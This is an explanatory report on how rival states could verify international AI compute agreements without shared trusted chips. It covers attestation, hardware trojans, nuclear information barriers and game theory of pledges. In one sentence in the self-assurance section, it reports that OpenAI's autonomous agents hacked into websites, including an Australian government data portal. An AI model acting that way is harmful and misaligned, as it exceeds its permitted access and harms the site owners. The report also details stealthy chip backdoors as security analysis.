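# International AI agreements that do not depend on mutually trusted hardware

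## What is a hardware trust anchor, and why is it hard for rivals to share one?

Rival governments may still want to agree on limits to artificial intelligence (AI), such as a ceiling on the size of new models or a ban on certain uses. States have agreed to similar limits before, on things such as missiles and chemical weapons, and most of the high-stakes agreements included verification. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement.

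AI is hard to verify because companies train and run advanced models on specialised chips inside data centres, and Harack and colleagues conclude that no state can reliably learn from outside, in any detail, what another state's chips are computing. Many proposals therefore rely on evidence from the chips themselves. A modern AI chip can issue an attestation, a signed statement about what the chip is and what software it is running, and an inspector can check the signature remotely. Every attestation depends on a small part of the chip, called the hardware trust anchor or root of trust, and on the secret keys inside it. All later security claims about the machine also depend on the anchor, so a state that suspects its rival of having tampered with it learns nothing from the attestation.

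### Provers, verifiers and their secrets

The prover is the state whose AI activity is being examined, and the verifier is the state that examines it. Under a mutual agreement, each state is both. Each term covers a state's companies as well as its government. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes that each party is, at worst, a government colluding with all its domestic companies. It assumes that, in this case, the prover tries to break the rules undetected and the verifier tries to steal the prover's secrets.

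The prover has to reveal enough to convince the verifier, but what it reveals may weaken it. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and give examples from older fields. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors in Iraq because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus against his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, partly because effective checks would have required collecting information about the civilian biotechnology industry, including trade secrets. In AI, the sensitive material includes a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its training data, customers' requests and, for armed forces, the location of the chips. The verifier may also have secrets. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) notes that a test of whether a model knows how to make biological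 weapons may itself contain that knowledge, and that a prover who sees the test beforehand can train its model to pass.

One possible solution is confidential computing, which uses chip features that keep data hidden from the machine's owner during processing and can attest to the code that ran. A prover could run an agreed test on its secret model, and the verifier would receive the result and a signed assurance that the right code produced it. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has demonstrated the idea with the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The parties inspected the code together, then ran it on data that each kept private from the others. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough to begin verifying commercial models, but he doubts that it would protect state secrets, because its designers did not build it to withstand attacks by the United States or China.

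Even a perfect chip of this kind would attest only to itself, and a chip in a hidden building sends no attestation to anybody. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can easily show that something exists but can hardly ever show that something does not. A state's declared compute is the AI computation it has reported, and its undeclared compute is the rest, whether at a known site or a hidden one. Counting chips helps somewhat to limit the undeclared part. If a state is known to own a million AI chips and can account for 900,000 of them, its undeclared compute is at most 100,000 chips, as long as no secret factory is making more.

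### One attestation, from the fuse to the report

One example is Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that offers confidential computing. Nvidia has published overviews and patents but keeps most of the components closed, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) had to reconstruct how this feature works in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They intercepted traffic between Nvidia's software and the chip and compared it with the patents.

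The procedure relies on digital signatures. A signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Only the secret key can produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it.

Nvidia's H100 has several small security processors, and only one, SEC2, can access the chip's identity key. Anyone relying on the chip's attestation report must first trust that the designers left no other route to that key and added no hidden function. Outsiders cannot confirm even the basic layout. Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia assigned attestation to one security processor in a conference talk and to another in its patents. They judged the difference harmless because both processors sit inside the trusted boundary, but they could not determine which description was correct.

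The factory burns a unique identity key into tiny fuses in the chip's silicon, and nobody can change it afterwards. Anyone relying on the chip has to trust that the factory built the circuit as designed and that nobody kept a copy of the key. Someone with a copy could make an ordinary computer pass for the chip.

A signature from an unknown key proves nothing, so the manufacturer also issues certificates, which are signed statements that a given key belongs to a genuine chip. The key that signs each certificate is itself certified by a higher key, up to a root key that the manufacturer controls. *C8s* (2026), a design for running cloud software under confidential computing, uses the standard name for the manufacturer's role, "Endorser". Anyone relying on the certificates has to trust whoever holds the root key. A government that stole that key, or compelled the manufacturer to use it, could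 certify a chip that does not exist.

When the machine starts, the H100 loads firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip. One of the security processors checks that the firmware carries Nvidia's signature before launching it. This blocks code that Nvidia hasn't signed, but not harmful code that Nvidia has signed by mistake or under orders, so the reader also has to trust the firmware signer.

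The chip next agrees on session keys with the host machine's central processor (CPU), so that data passing between them stays encrypted. Nvidia's system needs a CPU with its own confidential computing, from Intel or AMD, so anyone relying on the system must trust the CPU maker as well as Nvidia. A weakness in the CPU's confidential computing undermines the rest of the system, and researchers have published a series of flaws in both makers' versions.

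Finally, SEC2 produces the report. It derives a signing key from the identities embedded in the silicon and signs a description of the chip's state, including measurements, which are short digital fingerprints of the loaded firmware and settings. The reader checks the signature, follows the certificates up to the root and compares the measurements with the expected values. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes an arrangement for the next generation of chips in which the reader verifies a CPU report together with the Nvidia report, and the AI chip releases its session keys only after the chain of certificates proves valid.

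The mathematics is sound, but it gives a reader reason to believe the report only if they already trust the manufacturer. Some questions remain even for a reader who accepts every link. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's attestation does not show where the machine physically is. Gu and colleagues' threat model also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the connections inside. That exclusion is reasonable for a bank renting cloud servers, but under a treaty the suspected cheater owns the building and can draw on national laboratories.

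Two rivals need different assurances from the same anchor. If China runs American chips under an agreement with the United States, the American verifier may well accept the chips' reports, but China has to worry that the chips leak its secrets. If the chips are Chinese, the United States has to worry that the reports are false. Either side can refuse the other's chips because it cannot rule out a backdoor, even without evidence of one. China's wary response to Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips suggests that such refusals are already a practical problem. Cankaya's design requires each party to treat any information-processing chip made outside its own borders as untrusted, even after inspection.

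### What inspection can and cannot find

Engineers can inspect a chip by removing its packaging, photographing the circuit layer by layer, typically with an electron microscope, and comparing the pictures with the design. In *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) describe this process as expensive and slow, and it destroys the chip. An inspector can therefore examine only a sample and must trust the rest.

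Testing a sample of chips is more likely to reveal tampering when the cheater has altered more of them. If one chip in a hundred carried a malicious change, and the laboratory recognised the change every time, destructively examining 100 chips would have a 63 percent chance of exposing it, and examining 300 would have a 95 percent chance. But if only one chip in a delivery of 10,000 were altered, a sample of 300 would miss it 97 percent of the time.

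The laboratory may also miss the change. A hardware trojan is a malicious modification of a circuit, and before Becker and colleagues published their work, most known examples added components that a microscope could find. Manufacturers treat regions of silicon with dopants, impurities that determine how each region conducts. Becker and colleagues showed that swapping the dopant type in parts of an existing transistor changes its behaviour without adding components or moving any wires. In their simplest example, an inverter, which should turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, always outputs 1.

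They applied the method to a design derived from the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator keeps an internal state of 256 bits and encrypts part of it to produce each 128-bit output. If an attacker fixes some of the transistors that hold the state at known values, the generator can produce far fewer outputs, but they still look random because of the encryption. The attacker can choose how much unpredictability to leave. If they leave 32 bits, someone guessing a secret key would face about 4.3 billion possibilities, which a computer can easily work through, instead of roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸. The altered generator passed its built-in self-test and the standard statistical tests for random numbers from NIST, the US standards institute.

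Within a year, *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) disproved Becker and colleagues' belief that optical inspection could not reveal the swap. Sugawara's team used an electron microscope to distinguish all four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon on a purpose-built test chip. They first had to strip the chip down to its contact layer, and imaging that layer can take up to 16 times as many pictures as imaging a metal layer. Cankaya still describes such trojans as nearly impossible to detect even with electron microscopy, which overstates the case. The sounder objection to inspection is that it destroys each chip it examines and takes a lot of labour, because a current processor has billions of transistors.

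An inspector can also test a chip without destroying it, for example by comparing its power consumption with that of a "golden chip" known to be clean. According to Becker and colleagues, such comparisons can detect trojans no more than three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the whole design. On a chip of ten billion transistors, an addition of fewer than about a million could therefore pass unnoticed, and a dopant trojan adds none at all. Obtaining a golden chip is another problem, and Becker (2013) wrote "How to get it?" next to the golden chip on a conference slide. A rival that wants to inspect a Chinese chip may find that only China could supply a clean one for comparison.

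Some kinds of cheating cannot be detected by examining a chip under a microscope. If the backdoor is in the design itself, the chip will match the design. If someone at the factory kept a copy of the identity key, the chip will show no sign of it because the copy is stored elsewhere. Tampering is not necessarily common, and in 2014 Becker and colleagues knew of no reported hardware trojan outside the laboratory. But a verifier needs assurance that tampering is absent, and inspecting a leading-edge chip cannot provide it.

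### Three decades of nuclear electronics

Arms-control researchers faced the same problem long before AI chips mattered. Future treaties may require states to dismantle warheads, and inspectors would want to confirm that each warhead is real. They could check by measuring its radiation, because every nuclear weapon contains radioactive material, but a full measurement would also reveal how the weapon is built. Since the early 1990s, researchers have worked on information barriers, devices that take the sensitive measurement, analyse it internally and display only "pass" or "fail".

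In a nuclear warhead inspection, both parties must trust the measuring device, but for different reasons. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, distinguish certification from authentication. Certification assures the host, who owns the warhead, that the device leaks nothing. Authentication assures the inspector that the verdict comes from a true measurement and that the host has planted no hidden switch. A researcher quoted in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) said that a host who owns the weapon and also builds the equipment can "design a machine that always gives you a green light". In an AI agreement, the prover corresponds to the host and the verifier to the inspector.

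The prototypes worked as measuring instruments. Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States began one of the earliest in the late 1980s. A later American system, built to support talks with Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, needed five computers to measure six attributes of a warhead, and its successor ran a version of Windows XP. Britain and Norway produced two devices from 2007 on and published the circuit plans and software of the second. Nearly all the designers aimed for simplicity, but Kütt and Glaser judge that most did not achieve it. After thirty years no system had satisfied both a host and an inspector, which they attribute to distrust of the electronics.

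Their own solution was to use the MOS 6502, a processor designed in the 1970s that powered early home computers and arcade machines. It has 4,237 transistors, and a chip with just one billion would have about 236,000 times as many. Enthusiasts have photographed the 6502, drawn its complete circuit and built a working replica from separate transistors. "Scientists can literally check every transistor in the circuit," Kütt told Princeton Engineering. The chip's age also protects it, because nobody in 1975 could have planted a backdoor against an inspection system that no one had yet conceived.

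Kütt and Glaser put an Apple IIe, a home computer containing the 6502, to work as an information barrier. They connected a standard gamma-ray detector through two expansion cards of their own design. The machine counts 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, and sorts them by energy into twelve broad bins. It compares the count in each bin, Mᵢ, with the count Tᵢ from a trusted reference object, the template, by a simple statistic:

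χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ, summed over the twelve bins.

A small total means the two objects match. The researchers used a cobalt-60 source as the reference item and made an invalid item by adding a weak caesium-137 source. They ran 150 measurements on each, and the totals fell into two clearly separate groups. The program took up about 4,000 bytes.

This is a real but narrow achievement. The tests used laboratory sources in a mock-up, not a warhead. The expansion cards contain newer parts that would also need authentication, and methods for confirming that a particular 6502 matches the known design, such as X-ray microscopy, had not yet been tested. Cankaya says the field has failed at anything beyond extremely minimal chips. The Apple IIe fits that assessment, since its processor runs at one million cycles per second and can compare twelve numbers but cannot repeat any part of a modern AI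 model's training.

Other physicists tried to keep electronics away from the secret altogether. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) sent neutrons through two objects and used detectors filled with superheated droplets to record the difference. They could confirm that the objects were identical without learning their shape or composition. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) demonstrated the feasibility of a related method in which the physics of the measurement encrypts the sensitive information. Both methods are suited to verifying objects, but verifying an AI agreement means checking a computation, and at some point a digital machine has to process the answer.

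According to *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, states have so far collected their data, whenever possible, with nationally owned ground stations, satellites and other intelligence. Each state trusted only its own instruments, but it could see little inside sensitive buildings and could not share some findings without revealing how it had obtained them.

### The covert adversary

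Requiring a system that makes cheating impossible would rule out most agreements, given the current state of hardware trust. Cankaya and Harack et al. both assume a weaker opponent, the "covert adversary" described by cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, which cheats only if it expects to remain undetected. A state inside a treaty often fits this model because it wants the benefits of membership and would lose them if caught. Unlike an openly hostile attacker, it can't keep trying after it has been detected.

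Cankaya states the condition for deterrence, which in symbols reads

p × C > G,

where p is the probability of detection, C the cost to the cheater of being caught and G the gain from cheating. Take a gain of 10 and a cost of 30, in whatever units the state uses to weigh its interests. Cheating stops paying once 30p exceeds 10, that is, once the chance of detection rises above one in three. This version lets the cheater keep its gain after exposure. If exposure also wipes out the gain, a chance above one in four is enough.

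Many weak checks can together meet a detection threshold of one in three. Suppose a scheme of violations takes eight separate acts, each with an independent 5 percent chance of discovery. The chance that at least one is discovered is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 percent, which is just over the threshold if the whole scheme is worth 10.

The same inequality also shows when verification cannot deter cheating. At a gain of 40 and a cost of 30, the required probability would be above 1, which no inspection system could achieve. A state might see its choice this way if it were convinced that a secret AI project would bring lasting military superiority. Deterrence also depends on the cheater's own estimate of p, and Cankaya concedes that a state can rehearse attacks in secret on a replica of the monitoring equipment and use only those that work reliably.

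Detection also has to lead to blame. A mismatch in the records might come from a violation, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, and a cheater will blame a malfunction. If that excuse works half the time, the expected penalty for being detected falls from 30 to 15, and the probability of detection needed to deter cheating doubles to two in three. But a verifier that treated every glitch as a breach would soon wreck the agreement with false alarms. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to test the system for typical faults before using it, and to agree in advance on a sequence of disclosures and investigations that ends in a finding of either error or malice.

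## How much shared hardware trust does each kind of agreement need?

A state can use many kinds of evidence to raise its rival's risk of detection, including a signed report from a chip, a satellite photograph, or an engineer's account to an inspector. These require different amounts of trust between the two governments in each other's hardware. The engineer's account requires none, while the chip's report is worthless to a state that thinks the chip is rigged. One can therefore sort agreements by the minimum hardware trust the parties must share for them to work.

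This report sorts agreements into four levels by how much shared hardware trust they need. The scheme is the report's own synthesis, and published schemes sort by other things, such as how much access inspectors get or what the states have promised to do. Trust here means relying on a device without being able to check it.

### Four levels of hardware trust

At the lowest level, the parties do not need to trust any of the same hardware. Each state relies on its own instruments and computers, on people, or on what its inspectors can see. A spy satellite is a complicated digital machine, but the state that uses it also built it, so that state can learn from the images even if its rival doesn't believe them. If it uses the images to accuse the rival, however, the rival and any third country can dismiss them because they do not control the satellite.

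At the next level, the parties share trust only in simple parts that both can inspect. The best example is a passive fibre splitter, a piece of glass that divides the light in an optical cable into two identical signals. It has no transistors, software or keys, so there is little room for a backdoor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses splitters in a design for a gateway between a data centre and the outside world. A processor in the gateway turns the passing data into cryptographic commitments, short codes that fix a piece of data without revealing it, and sends them to the verifier. A splitter on the cable to the verifier gives the prover an identical signal, so the prover can confirm with its own equipment that the codes are correct and that nothing else is leaving. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*,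 an essay on the same approach, limits the parts that both sides must trust to "inspectable analog components".

The gateway is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. They also assume that someone physically monitors the building, since the splitter would miss any traffic the prover sent out over a second cable.

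One-way trust is more demanding. One party has to rely on a chip that the other could have corrupted while making or holding it. Suppose a Chinese data centre runs American chips that report their location to Washington. The United States has to rely on chips that China holds, but China does not need to believe the reports and can keep its secrets off those machines. The arrangement would not work in reverse. If American data centres had to send equivalent reports to Beijing, China would be relying on chips that Americans had designed and were guarding.

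Full mutual trust means that both states accept attestations from the same chip, and so trust its designer, factory, keys and firmware. One mechanism could then support almost any rule about computing. Scientists disagree about whether rivals can achieve this. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, reports expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". It adds that rivals would need multilateral audits of both hardware and software to be confident there were no secret backdoors. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, who concluded that no single technique for checking a chip's design or manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

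The following table classifies seven arrangements by the least hardware trust each needs. Rivals that reject each other's chips can still use those that need no more than inspectable parts, at least in principle, but not those that need one-way trust or more.

| Arrangement | Source of the evidence | Shared hardware trust |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assurance | A state's checks on its own systems, which the rival need not accept | None |
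| Outside observation | The observer's own satellites and other intelligence | None |
| Reports by people | Employees, interviewees and inspectors | None |
| Physical inspection of halts | Inspectors who see that machines are off or gone | None during a visit; inspectable parts if the parties use seals between visits |
| Cross-checks between separately trusted computers | One computer per side, with results that must match | Inspectable parts |
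| Asymmetric deal | A chip on which only one side has to rely | One-way |
| Shared anchor | Attestations that both sides accept | Mutual |

A low position on this scale does not indicate how good the evidence is. Self-assurance, for example, requires nothing from the rival but gives it no proof. Each position is also the minimum trust required, and negotiators can easily drift into requiring more. An inspector who counts disconnected machines does not need to trust their chips, but one who plugs in a laptop and reads the chips' usage logs must trust whatever wrote them.

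### Access, promises and kinds of proof

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the cooperation each requires. Five need little or no cooperation from the suspected state: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. The paper groups these as national technical means, the arms-control term for a state's own ways of observing another from outside, although including whistleblowers is less conventional. Three more need access to a site: inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The last two, chips that track their own location and chips that automatically report forbidden uses, need rules about how manufacturers build the hardware.

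Only the last category mentions hardware, and its test is whether manufacturers take part, regardless of whether a rival would believe them. This omission affects data centre inspections, which Wasil and colleagues list as a matter of access. They want inspectors to match chip identifiers against a declared inventory, which takes little equipment. They also want inspectors to catch unauthorised training inside a declared site, but acknowledge that this would probably require chips that keep activity logs, and they name doctored logs as one way for a state to escape detection. The same visit therefore needs almost no hardware trust to count the chips, but a good deal to establish what they were used for.

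Physical access and trust in hardware can often substitute for each other. Inspecting a halted site requires a lot of access but hardly any trust in chips, while remote location tracking requires hardly any access but a lot of trust in chips. A government that refuses to rely on foreign chips will usually have to admit more foreign inspectors to its sites or accept a less ambitious agreement.

Harack and colleagues started instead from what the states had agreed to do. They took one or two examples from each of five families of agreement and judged whether states could verify each one in 2025, and whether they could do so after five years of serious effort.

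| Family | Example | In 2025 | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | Joint work toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
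| Regulate | Rules on data centre computations | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Pooling scores best because international institutions usually give their members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the common resources. Transfers are politically feasible only if the sending state finds the risk of misuse tolerable. A state that receives AI chips and puts them to serious use also has to trust the sender's hardware with its own secrets, but the ratings do not include this one-way trust.

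Hardware trust makes the most difference for data centre computations, where the rating goes from "no" to "yes". Harack and colleagues describe two technical routes to that "yes". One relies on the confidential computing features already present in leading AI chips, and therefore on mutual trust. The other adds new network devices that make commitments about all the traffic. These devices can be much simpler than an AI chip, and the states might make them together in a factory that uses older technology. Harack and colleagues see an advantage in running both routes, because they have different roots of trust.

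Rivals that reject each other's chips cannot use the first route. The second, by the report's own account, still raises many unanswered questions about difficulty, cost and time. Both routes also rely on a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together, where agreed tests run on the prover's secret data. The data centre needs processors too, probably advanced ones if the tests involve running a large model. Harack and colleagues regard both verifying leading-edge chips and producing them jointly as open problems, so part of the trust problem remains at the data centre. Cankaya proposes to avoid it by having each side supply computers it trusts and comparing their results. For these rivals, the "yes" depends on whether such an approach can work.

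Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss a third scheme in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a Safe AI Forum paper. It has three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and consider how to pursue research and development on them that both countries can trust. But a method's category does not determine how much hardware trust it needs.

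A treaty that required "proof" of a computation without naming a method could mean anything from no trust in hardware to complete trust. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares several ways of showing that a computation was run correctly. A zero-knowledge proof is mathematical, keeps the secret data hidden, and doesn't depend on the chip that produced it, but it takes a lot of computation. Trusted execution, which includes confidential computing, is fast but requires trusting the chip's vendor. In replicated execution, several providers run the same job and a referee settles any disagreement, so only one provider has to be honest. "Infrastructure" is also ambiguous, since it could mean a glass splitter or a security processor inside an AI chip.

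*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by function (monitoring, verification or enforcement) and readiness. The mechanisms that a treaty needs most are the least mature. On-chip meters that count a chip's operations, for instance, might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Ansari argues that the hardware does not need to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals. This standard is sensible for an owner who interferes with a chip after delivery, but it does less for a state that suspects the manufacturer, because a backdoor in the original design involves no later tampering.

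### Four claims behind one rule

None of these schemes shows which part of an agreement the hardware trust is for. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, offer a better tool for that. They started from a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses and adapted it to AI computing on a large scale, by which they mean thousands of advanced chips working for several months. States or companies first declare which large clusters they own and what they use them for. The verifier then has four subgoals, each of which is a claim to check:

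- 1.A: The declarations about the work are true.
- 1.B: The declared work follows the rules.
- 2.A: Known sites have done no large-scale work beyond what the prover declared.
- 2.B: There are no large hidden sites.

If all four claims hold, the prover cannot have broken the rules on a large scale. Cheating requires only one of them to be false, and a careful cheater will choose whichever is hardest to check. Baker and colleagues therefore estimate that the regime's overall chance of detecting a violation is roughly the chance for its weakest subgoal. Suppose the verifier would catch a violation of any of the first three claims 60 percent of the time, but a hidden site only 5 percent of the time. The cheater would then build a hidden site, at a risk far below the one in three that the earlier deterrence example required. The paper also describes six layers of verification, each of which could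 in principle cover all four subgoals.

A ceiling on training compute is a good rule to apply the framework to because people have seriously proposed it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training. The limits are set in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of AI computing, and the coalition would track AI chips to check compliance.

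Suppose, for illustration, that an agreement limits the training of any one model to 10²⁶ operations, and that each chip can sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. This limit is ten times the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

**Does the declared work follow the rule?** For a ceiling, this is the easy part. A common approximation puts training compute at six operations for each parameter, or weight, and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training data). If a company declares a model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the total is

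6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is within the limit. Either government can do the sum on any computer it likes, so no shared device is necessary. They do have to agree on what counts. Ansari notes that a developer might get around a threshold through fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further, or distillation, which trains a new model on an older one's outputs. Other kinds of rule are much harder at this step. If the agreement said that a model must score below some limit on a test of weapons knowledge, somebody would have to run the secret model on the secret test, and both sides would have to believe the score.

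**Is the declaration true?** The company might have used 40 trillion tokens, which would bring the total to 1.2 × 10²⁶ and over the ceiling. The verifier can ask for part of the training to be rerun and check whether the result matches the declared one. This requires a digital device. The verifier has no reason to believe a result from the prover's computer alone, but using only the verifier's computer would require the prover to hand over its model and data. A chip that both sides trusted would solve the problem. Two computers, each trusted by one side, might also solve it if they were in a facility that lets out only the result of the comparison. Both sides would then need to trust only parts they can inspect. However, repeated computations would have to match, and small rounding differences between chips can prevent this. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*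 (2026) demonstrates that software can predict and reproduce such rounding exactly for inference, the running of a finished model. A ceiling on training would need something similar for training.

**Have known sites done anything else?** A company could truthfully declare one training run and conduct another, undeclared one on the same machines. The most direct check would be to read the number of operations from each chip. Ansari reports that Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record this number. But the counters are accessible through firmware, and Nvidia intended them for debugging, so Ansari considers them the weakest of three metering designs against a determined adversary. Under a mutual agreement, each state would also rely on counters in the other's data centres, so this check requires full mutual trust.

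The gateway with fibre splitters would lower the requirement to inspectable parts, but it records what enters and leaves the data centre and does not count operations. A prover could still train a forbidden model inside, though the gateway is meant to stop it from secretly sending the results out over the monitored cables. Cankaya and colleagues worked out the design for sites that answer customers' requests. They leave to later work whether taps between the chips, which would capture more of the training itself, are feasible. Rivals without a shared chip currently have less to rely on for this subgoal than for any other.

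**Are there hidden sites?** Even a fully trusted device in a declared data centre cannot reveal whether a state has hidden sites. The verifier has to count chips as they leave the factory and look for buildings, power supplies and people who know about the sites. None of that requires trust in the rival's hardware, but the count has to be very accurate. If a state could not account for 100,000 of its million chips, as in the earlier example, those chips would reach the ceiling in 29 days at the assumed speed. To ensure that hidden chips could not reach it within a year, the verifier would have to confirm that there were fewer than about 7,900, which means accounting for 99.2 percent of the million.

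Known sites need similar precision. A million chips can perform about 126 times the permitted amount of training in a year, so an accounting error of 0.8 percent could conceal a complete violation. The cheater would have to combine small amounts of computing from many places into a single training run. This may be difficult, but Harack and colleagues deliberately assume it will become practical with little loss of efficiency.

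The two gaps can also add up. A state might get half the operations from hidden chips and half from unrecorded hours at declared sites, and stay within the margin of error on both. Baker and colleagues suggest adding a buffer, for example by setting the threshold for each subgoal at half the overall threshold. The verifier could then tolerate about 4,000 hidden chips and an error of 0.4 percent at known sites. If the states set the ceiling at 10²⁷ operations instead, both allowances would be ten times as large.

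## What can rivals agree on if nobody checks?

In many agreements between rivals, neither side inspects the other. One government announces what it will do, and the other announces something similar. Such pledges don't require the governments to trust the same hardware or to take on the large task of accounting for 99 percent of a rival's chips. Whether they hold depends mostly on what each government would gain by breaking its word.

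### Checking oneself

A government still has reason to check whether it is keeping its own pledges. It can do this through self-assurance, which means checking its own systems with hardware it trusts. Attestation is more useful here than between rivals, because the government can choose a manufacturer it trusts and guard the building itself. If a government had promised that no AI system would fire a weapon without human approval, it could require each launch computer to attest that it is running the approved software. Auditors could match every launch order to the officer who authorised it, and testers could try to make the system fire with nobody at the controls.

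Governments need such checks because companies and armed forces do not always keep the promises governments make on their behalf. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI, an American company, acknowledged that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Before a government promises its rival that this won't happen, it must find out whether its own companies can prevent it.

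The United States and China each have only parts of such a system. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express in September 2026 that Chinese regulators can inspect a provider's training data and algorithms. But these powers apply to companies that offer a service to the public, and no rule gives an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory during model development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed such evaluators for American laboratories, but US regulations do not require them.

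The state may also publish what it finds. This has some value to a rival but proves little, because the state chose the auditors, the tests and the sites, and it can leave out whatever looks bad, including undeclared systems.

Publication does give the rival a standard to hold the state to. If a government has published a rule that a named officer must approve each strike, a defector or a leaked order could later show that it broke the rule. It would be much harder to show that it had broken a promise to use AI "responsibly". The state could also publish cryptographic commitments to its audit records every month. If the two governments later agreed on inspections, inspectors could use the commitments to detect records that had been rewritten, but not records that were false from the start.

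### When an unchecked pledge holds

Two small tables show when a pledge can survive without checks. Each state chooses either to restrain itself or to race, without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to state A, and the second is its value to state B. In this first case, racing alone is worth 3:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
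| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to show restraint, A gets 4 by doing the same and only 3 by racing, so it keeps its word out of self-interest. But if A fears that B will race, A does better by racing too, because it gets 2 instead of 1. Let q be the probability A assigns to B showing restraint. Restraint is then worth 4q + (1 − q) to A, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so restraint is better when q is above one half. A pledge that raised A's confidence in B's restraint from 40 to 60 percent would therefore change A's choice.

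In the other case, racing alone is worth 5:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing is now worth 5q + 2(1 − q), which is 1 more than restraint for every value of q. Both states therefore race and get 2, although both would prefer 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and an unchecked promise does nothing to solve it. The problem arises even if only one state is tempted. If A would get 5 by racing alone and B would get only 3, B expects A to race and so races too.

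A pledge to hold back may reveal little about a state's intentions, even when mutual restraint could last without enforcement. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed this out in 1990. In the first table, a state that intends to race gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival races, so it would make the same pledge as an honest state to encourage its rival to hold back.

A rival can learn more from a costly signal, an action that a state planning to cheat would lose too much by taking. Suppose each state will restrain itself only if it sees such a signal from the other. Being believed then gains an honest state 2 in the first table (4 instead of 2) and a cheater 3 in the second (5 instead of 2). If both lose the same amount by sending the signal, any loss large enough to deter the cheater also deters the honest state. A large budget for self-assurance is therefore weak evidence of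 good faith. The cheater has to lose more by sending the signal, say 4 against the honest state's 1. Destroying weapons is a good example, since a state that plans to use them gives up more by destroying them. A published, precise rule works somewhat differently, because most of the loss comes later and falls only on a state caught breaking it.

Repeated dealings can sometimes sustain restraint under the payoffs in the second table, as long as breaches eventually come to light. Suppose the two states face those payoffs every year, each values next year's results at 80 percent of this year's, and both race permanently once a breach becomes known. A cheater gains 1 a year until exposure and loses 2 a year afterwards. The cheater comes out behind if the breach is discovered within four years, but ahead if it stays secret for five. This assumes that the victim can still respond, which a lasting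 military lead could prevent.

### Which AI risks fit which table

Which payoff table fits an AI risk depends largely on how much of the harm falls on the state that causes it. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each state and racing alone is worth 5 if nothing goes wrong, but a serious accident would reduce that value by 10. A government that puts the chance of an accident at 5 percent values racing alone at 4.5 and is tempted to race. At 20 percent the value falls to 3, and restraint can sustain itself. The two options are equal at 10 percent. Two governments with identical interests could therefore behave differently because they disagree about the odds, and evidence about accidents might change their behaviour more than a promise would.

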